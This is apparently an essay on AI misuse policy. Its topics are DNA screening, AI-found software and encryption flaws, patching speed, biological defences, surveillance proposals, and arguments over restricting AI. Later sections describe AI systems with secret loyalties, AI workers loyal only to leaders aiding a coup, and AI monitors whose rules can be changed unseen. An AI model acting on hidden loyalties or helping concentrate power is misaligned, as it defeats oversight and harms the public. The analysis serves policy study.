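A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, so no outside company examines each order. The American policy therefore puts the check in the machine. A new synthesiser will have to block any job that an approved screening program has not authorised, and may work offline only under conditions that NIST has verified.

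The policy doesn't cover synthesisers already in use. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that manufacturers are encouraged to exchange them or buy them back, but don't have to. An old machine is like a downloaded model in that its maker can't add a safeguard without the owner's cooperation. Unlike a model, however, it can't be copied, needs a supply of chemicals, and eventually breaks. The gap should therefore shrink over the years, unless manufacturers in other countries sell new machines without checks.

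### Computer attacks

A hacker needs no material like plutonium or DNA. Unlike uranium, an attack program can be copied, so a thousand people can use the same one until the victims repair the flaw it exploits. The computers needed to run a capable model are easy to rent.

Controls on services can partly replace controls on a scarce material. Attackers usually need accounts with companies that provide computing power, internet addresses or email, and those companies can check identities and close accounts. These checks mostly stop beginners, because skilled criminals can use stolen accounts. Controls on payments work better against extortion. The criminal who used Anthropic's coding agent against 17 organisations still had to collect the ransoms, and banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can trace or freeze money. Payment controls don't stop spies or attackers who only want to destroy.

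Restricting access to the target comes closest to putting a physical limit on an attacker. A hacker on another continent can't directly reach a control system that has no outside connection, and can't make a pump exceed the pressure that a mechanical valve allows. These limits hold no matter how skilled the attacker is. But they have to be built separately into every power station and waterworks, whereas controls on DNA supply need to cover only the few hundred companies that serve the whole world.

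### What would wear the limits down

AI at the level of a human expert could help people get past the checks as well as design the weapon. Setting up a false company with a plausible website and research plan used to take time and some knowledge of the field, but AI can reduce the time and supply the knowledge. Providers can also use AI to examine customers more closely, and they can ask for evidence that generated text can't provide, such as confirmation from a known institution that the customer works there.

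An attacker might also avoid ordering DNA. The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall told *Science* that there are many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch, as 王 reports. Screening DNA orders doesn't block these methods, but they generally require more laboratory skill, and AI did little to improve novices' skill in the 2025 trial.

Attackers might also be able to buy that skill. Contract laboratories already run experiments for customers, and in automated laboratories robots do much of the handling. In *Without safeguards, AI-Biology integration risks accelerating future pandemics*, Wang, Huot and colleagues (2026) describe systems in which AI proposes a design, a laboratory tests it and the results guide the next proposal. This speeds up work on vaccines and could do the same for weapons.

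Hiring a laboratory could greatly improve an attacker's chance of success. In the earlier example of a project with five stages, AI raised that chance to about 4% but could not raise it above 5%, because the last stage depended on manual skill. If a hired laboratory raised the chance at that stage from 5% to 50%, the overall chance would be about 41%. But the laboratory would have staff or software that could see the work and refuse it. If such checks stopped nine attackers in ten, the overall chance would fall back to about 4%. Checks at contract laboratories could therefore become as important as checks on DNA orders. The duties in the American policy apply to the purchase and sale of DNA and synthesis machines, so they don't require a laboratory to ask why a customer wants an experiment done.

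Slow erosion of these controls is particularly dangerous because nothing visible happens at first. If controls hold the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year, the chance over 30 years is about 3%. If unregulated machines and laboratories spread so that the yearly chance doubles every five years, the 30-year chance is about 37%, with most of that risk in the last decade. A government that judged its controls by the absence of attacks would have little reason to tighten them until the danger was high. Regular tests with fake orders give an earlier warning, and NIST is due to carry out such tests on American suppliers.

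## Strengthening defences before a capability spreads

When a fake order gets through, a government learns of a gap in its controls while there is still time to close it. Toner would like to handle AI misuse in general this way. Developers usually learn what their best models can do some months before everyone else can get the same ability. Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer, because people know what attackers will soon be able to do and have limited time to prepare.

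Toner's strategy is to forecast a dangerous capability, delay its spread a little, and use the time to build defences. Better forecasts, for example from uplift trials, let that work start earlier, and keeping new models private for a while gives it longer to continue. She therefore accepts some restrictions to gain time, though she thinks a permanent attempt to keep the capability from spreading would be invasive and ineffective. When she presses people who call for nonproliferation, she finds that many want only a year or two of delay, so the disagreement is often smaller than it sounds.

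For computer security, she suggests helping the operators of power grids and similar systems rework their practices, and building each new AI skill into widely used defensive software before attackers have it. For biology, she lists vaccines and drugs that work against many diseases, stocks of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, and checks on DNA orders. She isn't an expert in either field and offers the lists only as sketches.

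Whether a buffer is long enough depends on a simple comparison. Let *w* be the warning people get before the first model has the capability, and *l* the lag until anyone can use it. The buffer is enough only if

*w* + *l* > *A*,

where *A* is the time needed to find the weaknesses, develop a remedy and get it into use everywhere that matters. The last of these often takes longest.

Toner acknowledges that the strategy may fail even against a single threat, because the buffer may be too short or the adaptation too difficult. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she writes, "then I don't particularly like our chances".

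Overlapping threats are a problem because the same engineers and officials have to deal with all of them. If a new dangerous capability appears every six months and each takes 18 months to adapt to, three efforts are under way at any time. If one appears every month, there are 18, and the work would fall behind even if each buffer would have been long enough on its own.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

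*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the possible defences by where they act in a sequence of steps: a developer builds a capability, it reaches users, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Filters and limits on access act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the later ones, to reduce the damage from a capability that people already have.

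Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive, defence keeps the use from causing the initial harm, and a remedy limits the damage after that. Bernardi and colleagues apply this to attacks on critical infrastructure, and it suits a deliberately released disease equally well:

| | Computer attack on a power grid | Released disease |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Agreements between states to track and prosecute attackers | Checks on DNA orders |
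| Defend | Repair flaws, share warnings of intrusions | Clean indoor air, masks |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid | Treatment, vaccination during the outbreak |

Remedies are easy to undervalue. The hazard rate used in earlier sections counts only attacks that kill millions, so hospital generators that keep a blackout from killing that many people lower the rate just as a repair that prevents the blackout does. But a remedy has to work faster than the damage grows, which is much easier in a blackout than in an epidemic.

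Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. They call a society's capacity to keep doing this its resilience. Knowing how to respond is not enough, as societies took decades to act on smoking even after people understood its harm well. They also observe that people rarely adapt enough without deliberate intervention. Road deaths, for example, fell because of speed limits and safety campaigns as well as more careful pedestrians.

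### Finding flaws and installing the repairs

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, released urgent fixes for two flaws more than a decade old. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had noticed several bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security company Calif used AI to show that attackers could exploit them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a key part in the work, according to *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026). Calif told the PHP Foundation privately, months before the fixes were released. The mass break-ins that many people feared mostly did not happen.

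Here the adaptation buffer worked more or less as intended. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI presented the case as one in which frontier AI found the problem before attackers did. That is probably right, although a spy agency that had found the flaws earlier would have kept them secret. The case also shows that a flaw's danger can change while the software stays the same. Maintainers have lists of bugs they once judged harmless, and better AI gives them a reason to review those bugs.

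A software fix protects only the systems on which it is installed. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware disrupted British hospitals two months after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited. Releasing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw, so people who don't install the fix may be in more danger than before.

Open-weight models have recently matched hosted ones at hacking after about five months. If defenders get those five months, or 150 days, and spend 60 of them finding and fixing the flaws, they have 90 days left to install the fixes. If half the remaining vulnerable machines are fixed every *h* days, the share still vulnerable after those 90 days is 2^(−90/*h*). The table also shows the share that would remain vulnerable if defenders had three more months.

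| Time for half the remaining machines to get the repair | Still vulnerable after a 150-day buffer | After a 240-day buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 30 days | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 90 days | 50% | 25% |
| 365 days | 84% | 71% |

These halving times are illustrative, but their range is realistic. Phones and browsers that update themselves are near the top of the table, while factory controllers and medical devices, which may need a technician's visit and a planned shutdown, are near the bottom. A longer buffer greatly helps people who already install repairs quickly, but it does little for the slowest, who include many of the operators whose failure would be most dangerous. For them, speeding up installation matters more than delaying attackers.

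The comparison also makes defence look easier than it is, because it includes only one batch of flaws. Four weeks after the PHP repairs, the US government urged organisations to install another urgent repair, for Java, a language that many large companies depend on. Calif had again used AI to help find the bug.

### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

Replacing a flawed method of encryption takes much longer than fixing a program. Encryption keeps messages secret with mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They have restricted access to the findings and are keeping the methods and exact dates of discovery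 secret.

Three days earlier, the White House cyber director's office, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA had said jointly that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" but that industry should upgrade quickly. British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies also called for a faster transition to post-quantum cryptography, according to *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026).

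The defenders were lucky that replacements already existed. Cryptographers have long expected quantum computers to break some current methods, and NIST had spent eight years choosing new ones before it published the first standards in 2024. These post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics, which the new findings do not affect. If the work had begun with the AI discoveries, just agreeing on a replacement would probably have taken longer than any plausible buffer before the capability spread.

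Installing quantum-resistant encryption is still slow. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their target for finishing the switch on their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Others will take longer, as Otto (2026) describes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Google's target is 2029, and an executive order has moved the US government's deadline from 2035 to 2030. New equipment for national security systems must use the new encryption from January 2027, but some older equipment cannot be updated.

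Suppose the unreleased models reach the market early in 2027 and open-weight models match them five months later. Anthropic and OpenAI would then finish strengthening their defences at about the time the ability to find cryptographic weaknesses became widely available, while Google would be more than a year late and the government about three years late. This timing is a guess, because nobody has measured how far open-weight models lag in cryptography. Finding such weaknesses may also take expert guidance and a great deal of computing power, and the weaknesses may not lead to practical attacks. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts had seen no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption but still advised companies to hurry.

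For some secrets, the time to strengthen defences has already run out. The NSA warns that spies are recording encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A company that changes its encryption in 2027 will protect its future messages but not those copied in 2026.

Secrecy helped defenders by denying attackers a starting point, but it also caused confusion. On 2 December Otto connected the government's warning to papers Anthropic had just published on lattices, the branch of mathematics behind two of the new standards. Anthropic had written that its method broke nothing in practice but left the company "somewhat less confident" in those standards over the long run. A reader could easily have concluded that the recommended replacements were the problem. Three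 days later the two companies explained that the lattice papers were unrelated to the withheld weaknesses.

Those papers suggest that the next replacement may not be the last. Otto quotes a security executive who wants organisations to build "crypto-agility", which means knowing where they use each method and being able to swap it without disrupting their business. An organisation that achieves this shortens *A* for this discovery and every later one.

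Secrecy also leaves outsiders unable to judge how serious the weaknesses are. The NSA, which heard first, breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it had some reason to exploit the findings quietly, but it chose to warn people. Anthropic and OpenAI defend their testing with an argument from the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses independently, within months, which supports that argument and makes it unlikely that the methods will stay secret for long.

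### The cost of hurrying

Adaptation can itself cause damage. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes a series of failures that hit large organisations within a week in November 2026. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded American flights for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the NSA had trouble on 17 November.

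Many people suspected that these failures had a common cause, but the government and the companies said they had no evidence of one, or of a cyberattack. Officials have linked only the NSA's outage to security repairs. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not come back up after the agency installed the PHP repairs, and CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same explanation. The NSA itself spoke of "scheduled routine maintenance". Microsoft traced its failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, but did not say what the fix was for.

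*NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the NSA's internal network for classified messages was disrupted for three days, though two sources said intelligence work on the Middle East did not suffer. If an agency with the NSA's resources had this much trouble four weeks after the fixes came out, a small hospital or water company is unlikely to do better.

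Organisations may still be right to hurry repairs, as an invented example shows. Suppose a hurried repair has a 2% chance of shutting a company down for three days, and two weeks of testing would remove that chance. Hurrying then causes 0.06 days of disruption on average. Suppose also that an unrepaired system has a 0.2% chance each day of suffering an attack that would disrupt the company for 30 days. Waiting two weeks then causes 0.84 days of disruption on average, 14 times as much as hurrying. If the daily chance of attack were only 0.01%, waiting would cause about 0.04 days of disruption and would be slightly better. So as AI makes attacks on newly announced flaws more likely, sensible companies will test repairs less and accidentally disrupt their own systems more often.

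The averages do not show the danger of many organisations failing at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in a day, because customers around the world received it at almost the same time. Software makers can reduce this danger by sending a fix to a small share of machines first and checking for problems. That takes hours or days, so it uses little of the buffer.

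### Vaccines, masks and clean air

Biological defences take longer to build than software defences, and immunity can't be sent out as an update. The covid vaccines were the fastest ever developed. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna had designed its vaccine two days later. Britain authorised the first vaccine with full trial results, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence appeared. A year after that, most people in the poorest countries had not had a first dose. Since 2021 governments and vaccine developers have aimed to cut the 326 days to 100.

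| Defence | Prepared beforehand | Started during the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detection | Runs all the time | Months to build a monitoring network |
| Protective equipment | Days, from a stockpile | Months of shortages, as in 2020 |
| Air cleaning | Already working | Days for portable filters, years to refit buildings |
| Vaccine | 100 days is the target | 326 days for covid, then more time to reach everyone |

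Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late to stop a fast epidemic on its own. If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every five days, about 105 million will be infected after 100 days. If masks, clean air and fewer contacts lengthen the doubling time to 20 days, the number will be 3,200, leaving far more people for the vaccine to protect.

Measures such as air cleaning and masks can end an outbreak without a vaccine if they block enough infections. When each infected person infects *R* others, the outbreak shrinks once measures prevent more than 1 − 1/*R* of the infections, which is two-thirds for *R* = 3. Air cleaning that prevented 40% of infections, plus masks that prevented half of the rest, would prevent 70%, slightly more than needed. The individual measures don't have to be very effective, as long as people use them all at the same time.

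Earlier detection gives defenders more time. If infections again double every five days, noticing an outbreak 15 days earlier leaves one-eighth as many infected people to trace and isolate. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage, which may reveal a new disease before doctors notice a pattern among their patients. This method is most valuable against a disease that spreads for weeks before anyone feels ill, a trait that a deliberate attacker might prefer.

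Toner judged in spring 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. One of the measures on her list, American screening of DNA orders, is now set to take full effect in October 2027, about two and a half years after her warning. Stockpiling masks would have taken less time, and refitting a country's buildings would take far more. Most of the lasting defences against biological misuse will therefore come too late unless the lag in biological ability is several years, and nobody has published a good measurement of that lag. The small uplift found in laboratory trials so far is a better reason for hope than the speed of preparation.

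### Whether better AI gives defenders the advantage

Optimists argue that defenders will have more and better AI than attackers. Large companies and governments can pay for more computing power than a terrorist group can, and they get the best models first. If both sides use AI to search for flaws, the defenders ought to win.

Defenders who get a capability first must still repair nearly every flaw to be fairly safe, because an attacker needs to find only one. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and its maker repairs 95 of them. If an attacker with a weaker model has only a 20% chance of finding each of the remaining five, the chance of finding at least one is still 67%. If the maker repairs 99, the chance falls to 20%.

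But this calculation assumes that the two models find different flaws. If the weaker model finds only flaws the stronger one has already found, an attacker using it will find nothing to exploit in a program whose maker searched thoroughly and whose users installed the repairs. This is the optimists' best argument, and models trained in similar ways probably do find many of the same flaws. The main problem would then be getting repairs installed, and having the best model helps much less with that than with finding flaws.

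Extra computing power also helps defenders less than it seems, because they have to divide it among many systems. A country with 100 times an attacker's computing power and 1,000 separately designed systems to protect can give each system only a tenth of what the attacker can use against one. Defenders can concentrate their effort too when systems share software, since one thorough search of PHP for flaws protects every website that uses it. Defenders therefore have the advantage in widely used software that updates itself, while attackers have it in old or custom-built systems that nobody else has a reason to examine.

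Early access helps defenders only if it reaches the people responsible for the weak systems and they have the staff to act on it. The type of harm matters too, because computer security can survive a steady rate of failures, while even one failure of biological security may be too many. If each of 1,000 hospitals has a 99.9% chance of resisting a cyberattack, the chance that at least one is breached is 63%. That would be terrible for its patients, but the other hospitals could take them in and repair the flaw in their own systems. A contagious disease needs only one release to spread quickly from one city to others.

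AI does less to speed up biological defence, because designing a vaccine was never the slow part. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days, less than 1% of the time until the first authorisation. Even if AI cut the design time to two minutes, trials, manufacturing and delivery would take almost as long as before. AI could help choose better candidates and plan trials, but immune responses take time to develop, and regulators need to see whether volunteers fall ill.

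### Building defences that last

If defence is harder in some fields than in others, governments and investors can try to change the order in which technologies arrive. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed this in a 2023 essay and called it "defensive acceleration". He wanted faster work on technologies that protect people without giving anyone much new power to attack, such as air filters, disease detection and software with mathematically proven security. He preferred them partly because they don't need a central authority to decide who can be trusted. Bernardi and colleagues cite the essay when they recommend that governments give AI companies incentives to develop defensive systems and make them available.

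The case for defensive acceleration is strongest where a technology is clearly defensive, such as an air filter, which is useless as a weapon. A program that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, so developing it faster helps defenders only if they get it first and can act on the results. Defensive acceleration does not by itself slow dangerous work, so defences have to advance faster than the threats. Many of the best defences mostly protect people other than the buyer, so private buyers will pay for too few of them without public money.

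Fire safety, which protects buildings instead of restricting matches, suggests what success might look like. Nielsen thinks something similar is possible for disease. He repeats a half-joking observation, which he credits to Carl Shulman, that high-security laboratory space costs only a small multiple of San Francisco property, with both very roughly $1,000 per square foot. His point is that a rich society could afford to make its buildings much safer if biological disasters became common or severe enough.

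A rough calculation supports a modest version of this. American commercial buildings have about 100 billion square feet of floor space. Cleaner air at an assumed $10 per square foot would cost $1 trillion, or $50 billion a year over 20 years. That annual cost is less than a fifth of what Americans spent on fire protection in 2014. Rebuilding all of the space at $1,000 per square foot would cost $100 trillion, more than three times the country's annual output. Cleaner air would also prevent a good deal of ordinary flu, and it works against a new disease before anyone has identified it. With regular filter changes, a ventilation system keeps working even after politicians have lost interest.

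Disease is harder to defend against than fire, however, for two reasons. An attacker can get around a building's defences by choosing a disease that spreads through food or touch, whereas fires don't adapt to sprinklers. Cities could also improve their codes after each of many fires, but they wouldn't get repeated chances to learn from attacks that kill millions. Nielsen expects that disasters in the next decade or two would make ambitious protection politically realistic, and wants people to develop the ideas now. Even then, buildings would become safer only slowly. Fire codes mostly spread as cities put up new buildings, and an office block that opens in 2027 with poor ventilation will probably still be in use in the 2060s.

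## Surveillance and concentrated power as costs of prevention

Making buildings safe against disease will take decades, and a vaccine may come too late for a fast epidemic. A government that can't wait could try to find attackers and stop them before they act. In principle this works whichever AI model they use and wherever they get their materials. But officials would have to watch a great many innocent people, and could misuse what they learn. Letting only a few trusted people control the best AI carries a similar risk, because they may not deserve that trust.

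### Bostrom's worldwide surveillance system

Bostrom argues that two changes together would protect civilisation against most of the vulnerabilities he describes. The first is preventive policing good enough to stop almost any individual or small group from committing a very serious crime. The threat of punishment is not enough, because some people would destroy a city even if they were certain to be caught, so police would have to intercept them while they were still preparing.

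The second change is global governance strong enough to make unwilling states cooperate. This matters for terrorism because a single country without such policing could shelter attackers. Bostrom writes that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a state that refused to watch its citizens because its constitution protects privacy would be like a failed state that harbours pirates. He adds that one dominant superpower imposing the rules on everyone else would be enough to deal with this danger.

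He illustrates intensive policing with an imagined "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, an official watches the recording and can question the wearer or send the police. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigator needs them. Both people and AI monitor the officials for abuse. Encryption would not protect a plotter, since the cameras could see the screen.

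Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global GDP. For today's 8.3 billion people, that is about $1.2 trillion a year. The number of staff needed would depend on how often the AI raised false alarms. If it raised one per wearer per year, and an official needed five minutes to review each, the work would take about 380,000 full-time officials. At one per wearer per week, it would take about 20 million.

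Prevention would also harm innocent people. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, which he finds plausible, about 830,000 innocent people would be imprisoned worldwide.

A short calculation explains why extreme threats lead to such extreme remedies. Let *B* be the harm that stopping an attacker prevents and *c* the harm of investigating an innocent person. Investigating somebody who has a chance *p* of being an attacker is worthwhile if

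*p* > *c* / (*B* + *c*).

Suppose an attack would kill a million people, and a wrongful investigation is a thousandth as bad as a death. Investigating someone is then justified if the chance that they are plotting such an attack is above one in a billion. Bostrom guesses that the average person's chance is a thousand times higher than that, which would justify investigating everyone alive. The calculation leaves out what officials might do with the power to investigate everyone.

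Bostrom says almost nothing in his paper about the drawbacks of surveillance and doesn't judge whether it would be worth having. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He does warn that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority persecute people with unusual lives, and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking key biological materials and checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories.

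He argues for going further because a system like the Panopticon would take years to build, while a new danger might come with only days of warning. A state could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but he admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for the first government that wanted to use it. He also argues that a system designed carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

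### Why cheaper AI means watching more people

Inspectors who began with a few AI companies would end up watching almost everyone as powerful models became cheaper to build, like the ever-cheaper uranium in Toner's comparison. By the estimate used earlier, anyone who could afford a used car could match a $100 million model after about eight years.

When developers publish model weights, preventing misuse requires broader surveillance sooner. Once a developer releases a model that needs 40 professional chips, the government has to monitor everyone who rents that many. Within about a year, an equally capable model may run on one gaming card, and the government would then have to monitor what people do on their home computers.

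A government that monitors more people probably also needs more information about each of them, because it needs a more accurate program to keep false alarms manageable. A program that wrongly flags one innocent subject in a thousand raises one false alarm among 1,000 companies, but 100,000 among 100 million computer owners.

Some kinds of monitoring don't become more intrusive as AI gets cheaper. Checking orders for synthetic DNA is one, because the number of companies that sell it doesn't grow. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites DNA monitoring as a measure that reduces some biological risk with little downside. It leaves open whether surveillance could prevent harm if nearly everyone could use advanced AI. The least intrusive policy is therefore to monitor the scarce things an attacker needs for as long as they stay scarce, though computer attacks require very little that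 is scarce.

### Limiting the intrusion

Democracies also abuse surveillance. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the researcher Steven Feldstein's finding that even democracies with strong legal traditions "frequently fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programs". According to *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), a European Parliament committee documented many cases of democratic governments using spyware against their own citizens.

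Nielsen is nonetheless surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. He asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic threats while guaranteeing at least as much liberty as people have now. He uses "provable" to mean having very strong safeguards, with mathematical proofs where possible. He has not worked out a design. He is encouraged that most existing systems have little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious improvements to make.

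One promising idea is to have AI do the monitoring. Boaz Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, proposes that only AI monitors should see users' data, with clear rules about what they may report and strict limits on how long the data is kept. Barak is a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, though he writes in a personal capacity. Unlike a human official, an AI monitor can have its memory erased after each check, which prevents it from later sharing what it saw or building up a file on someone. But whoever writes its rules can change them, and the people being monitored would have no easy way to tell.

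*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations that may harm users psychologically, recommends scoring the AI's answers instead of the user's messages, testing the detector on artificial conversations so that staff need not read real ones, and encrypting the results and keeping them only briefly. These methods could also help in a search for attackers. The study's last recommendation is that nobody use the detections to judge individual users, which could not work in such a search because someone eventually has to identify a person to stop an attack.

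Bostrom's "structured transparency" would require several independent bodies to agree before anyone could see a person's data. Cryptographers can already do this by splitting a key into, for example, five shares, any three of which unlock the records. If each holder had an independent 10% chance of agreeing to an improper request, at least three would agree about 0.9% of the time. This protection depends on the holders being independent, so it disappears if one president appoints all five.

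| Safeguard | What it prevents | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Court warrants | Searches without a stated reason | In use, mainly for individual suspects |
| Encryption and early deletion | Theft or later reuse of the data | In use |
| Split keys | One official acting alone | The cryptography works; nobody has shown it in a population-wide system |
| Independent audit | Hidden abuse by the operator | In use, but auditors often depend on the operator for access |
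| AI monitors with no human access | Snooping by staff | Companies use AI monitors, but people can usually review what they flag |
| Provably beneficial surveillance | Abuse of any kind | An idea without a design |

Even a perfectly private monitor needs a rule for when to alert the police. The Canadian province of British Columbia is suing OpenAI over a deadly school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the province alleges that the company had flagged ChatGPT conversations linked to the attack but did not warn the police. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, presents the case as a conflict between the duties to report threats and to protect users' confidentiality. If the allegation is true, more surveillance would not have helped, because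 the company already had the information. A company that fears such lawsuits may start reporting far more people, most of them harmless.

### Misuse by whoever controls the AI

Restricting powerful AI to trusted organisations avoids some of this surveillance, but gives those organisations an advantage over everyone else. Amodei argued in 2023 that the people in control of a model able to take over the world could use it to do so themselves. This applies as much to a government or an AI company as to terrorists. He told Patel that controlling such systems would need a politically legitimate process involving their builders, elected authorities and the people the systems affect. He didn't want to simply hand a model to the United Nations or to whoever happened to be in office. He accepted some central control until the safety problems were solved, but could not say what the controlling body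 would look like.

A small group could seize power using AI much less capable than a model that can take over by itself. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how senior officials in a government or an AI project might use exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in weapons development, planning, persuasion and hacking. Two other dangers are AI workers loyal only to the institution's leaders, and AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Davidson et al. think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

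Coups have always needed many helpers, any of whom might refuse or talk. If each helper has an independent 1% chance of exposing the plot, a plot with 1,000 helpers has a 0.004% chance of staying secret, compared with 37% for 100 helpers and 90% for ten. AI systems that do the work of soldiers and clerks could remove this natural protection by reducing the number of helpers needed, much as expert-level AI removes a terrorist's need for colleagues who might notice the plot.

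Barak similarly argues that AI tax inspectors would not resign or expose a government that ordered them to pursue its opponents. Some developers hope to train models that refuse to help with such abuses, but Barak doesn't want to rely on that. He says a model in a secret facility has too little information about the outside world to determine whether it is helping with a crime, and armed forces will want models that seldom refuse. He would rather give strong AI to the press, citizens and official watchdogs, so that they can keep up with the government.

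Nielsen's test for AI safety work is whether it makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society. He thinks the second is nearly always the better contribution. Filters on hosted models do badly on this test because they work only while a few companies control access, whereas clean air and disease monitoring do well. Project Glasswing is harder to classify, since Anthropic chose who could use its model, but the chosen organisations repaired software that millions of other people depend on. The test is useful for spotting side effects, but it doesn't measure how much a policy reduces the danger of an attack, so it isn't enough on its own to judge a policy.

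Prudent restriction is also hard to tell from a grab for power while it is happening. *The coup that arrived early*, a commentary on Glasswing, notes that the report by Davidson and colleagues gives no clear way to distinguish the two. Leaders could demand exclusive access on security grounds in either case. One indication is how long the exclusive access lasts. Glasswing's lasted nine weeks before the public got a model of the same class.

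Barak objects more generally to reserving advanced AI for "the blessed few". He argues that if a developer trusts its safeguards enough to let a model train its successor or serve the armed forces, it should be able to make the model safe enough for the public. He also thinks failures in closed settings are more likely to go unnoticed. The argument is stronger for accidents than for misuse. A company can trust its own engineers with a model that would be dangerous in the hands of a few strangers among a billion users, and Barak concedes that closed and public settings face different kinds of attack. He accepts restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks, and sees refusals to help with biological weapons as a way to gain time.

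### The case against extraordinary intervention

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan oppose many of these measures in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that three features make a government intervention more extraordinary: it acts on predicted instead of demonstrated harm, it burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification they think it needs.

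By these criteria, the American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was about as extraordinary as AI policy has been. It was based on what users might do with a jailbreak, it cut off every foreign user, and the executive branch imposed it without publishing its evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan support DNA screening, although it also acts on predicted harm and inconveniences innocent customers. Their position is consistent because they treat how extraordinary a measure is as a matter of degree, and the inconvenience to each customer is small.

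Critics of AI nonproliferation think it would become steadily more demanding. Open-weight models are only months behind the best hosted ones, so a government enforcing nonproliferation would have to restrict open-weight models, license new releases and perhaps control what researchers publish. It would need further powers when the next dual-use technology arrived. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat these controls, and the damage would be worse in a society that had relied on them and neglected its defences.

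The essay cites the American campaign against encryption software in the 1990s as a precedent. The government restricted exports, proposed a guaranteed way to read private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The comparison is limited because encryption mainly protects people, while detailed help with pandemic viruses has far fewer ordinary uses. A mistaken restriction on that help would therefore do society less harm.

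The journalist Sebastian Mallaby defends the opposite priority in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* (2026). He considers nonproliferation urgent and wants a federal authority that would test every frontier model before release, as regulators test medicines and aircraft, and could block dangerous models. He also criticises the government's improvised treatment of Anthropic. A testing authority created by Congress would still have the first two features of an extraordinary intervention, but not the third.

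Mallaby warned in June that if China released a model as capable as Mythos, every criminal organisation would get it, and that such a model could "basically bring down modern capitalism". By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 on several simulated networks, and a month later nothing of the kind had happened. One month is too short to judge the long-run danger, but the warning at least overstated the immediate effect.

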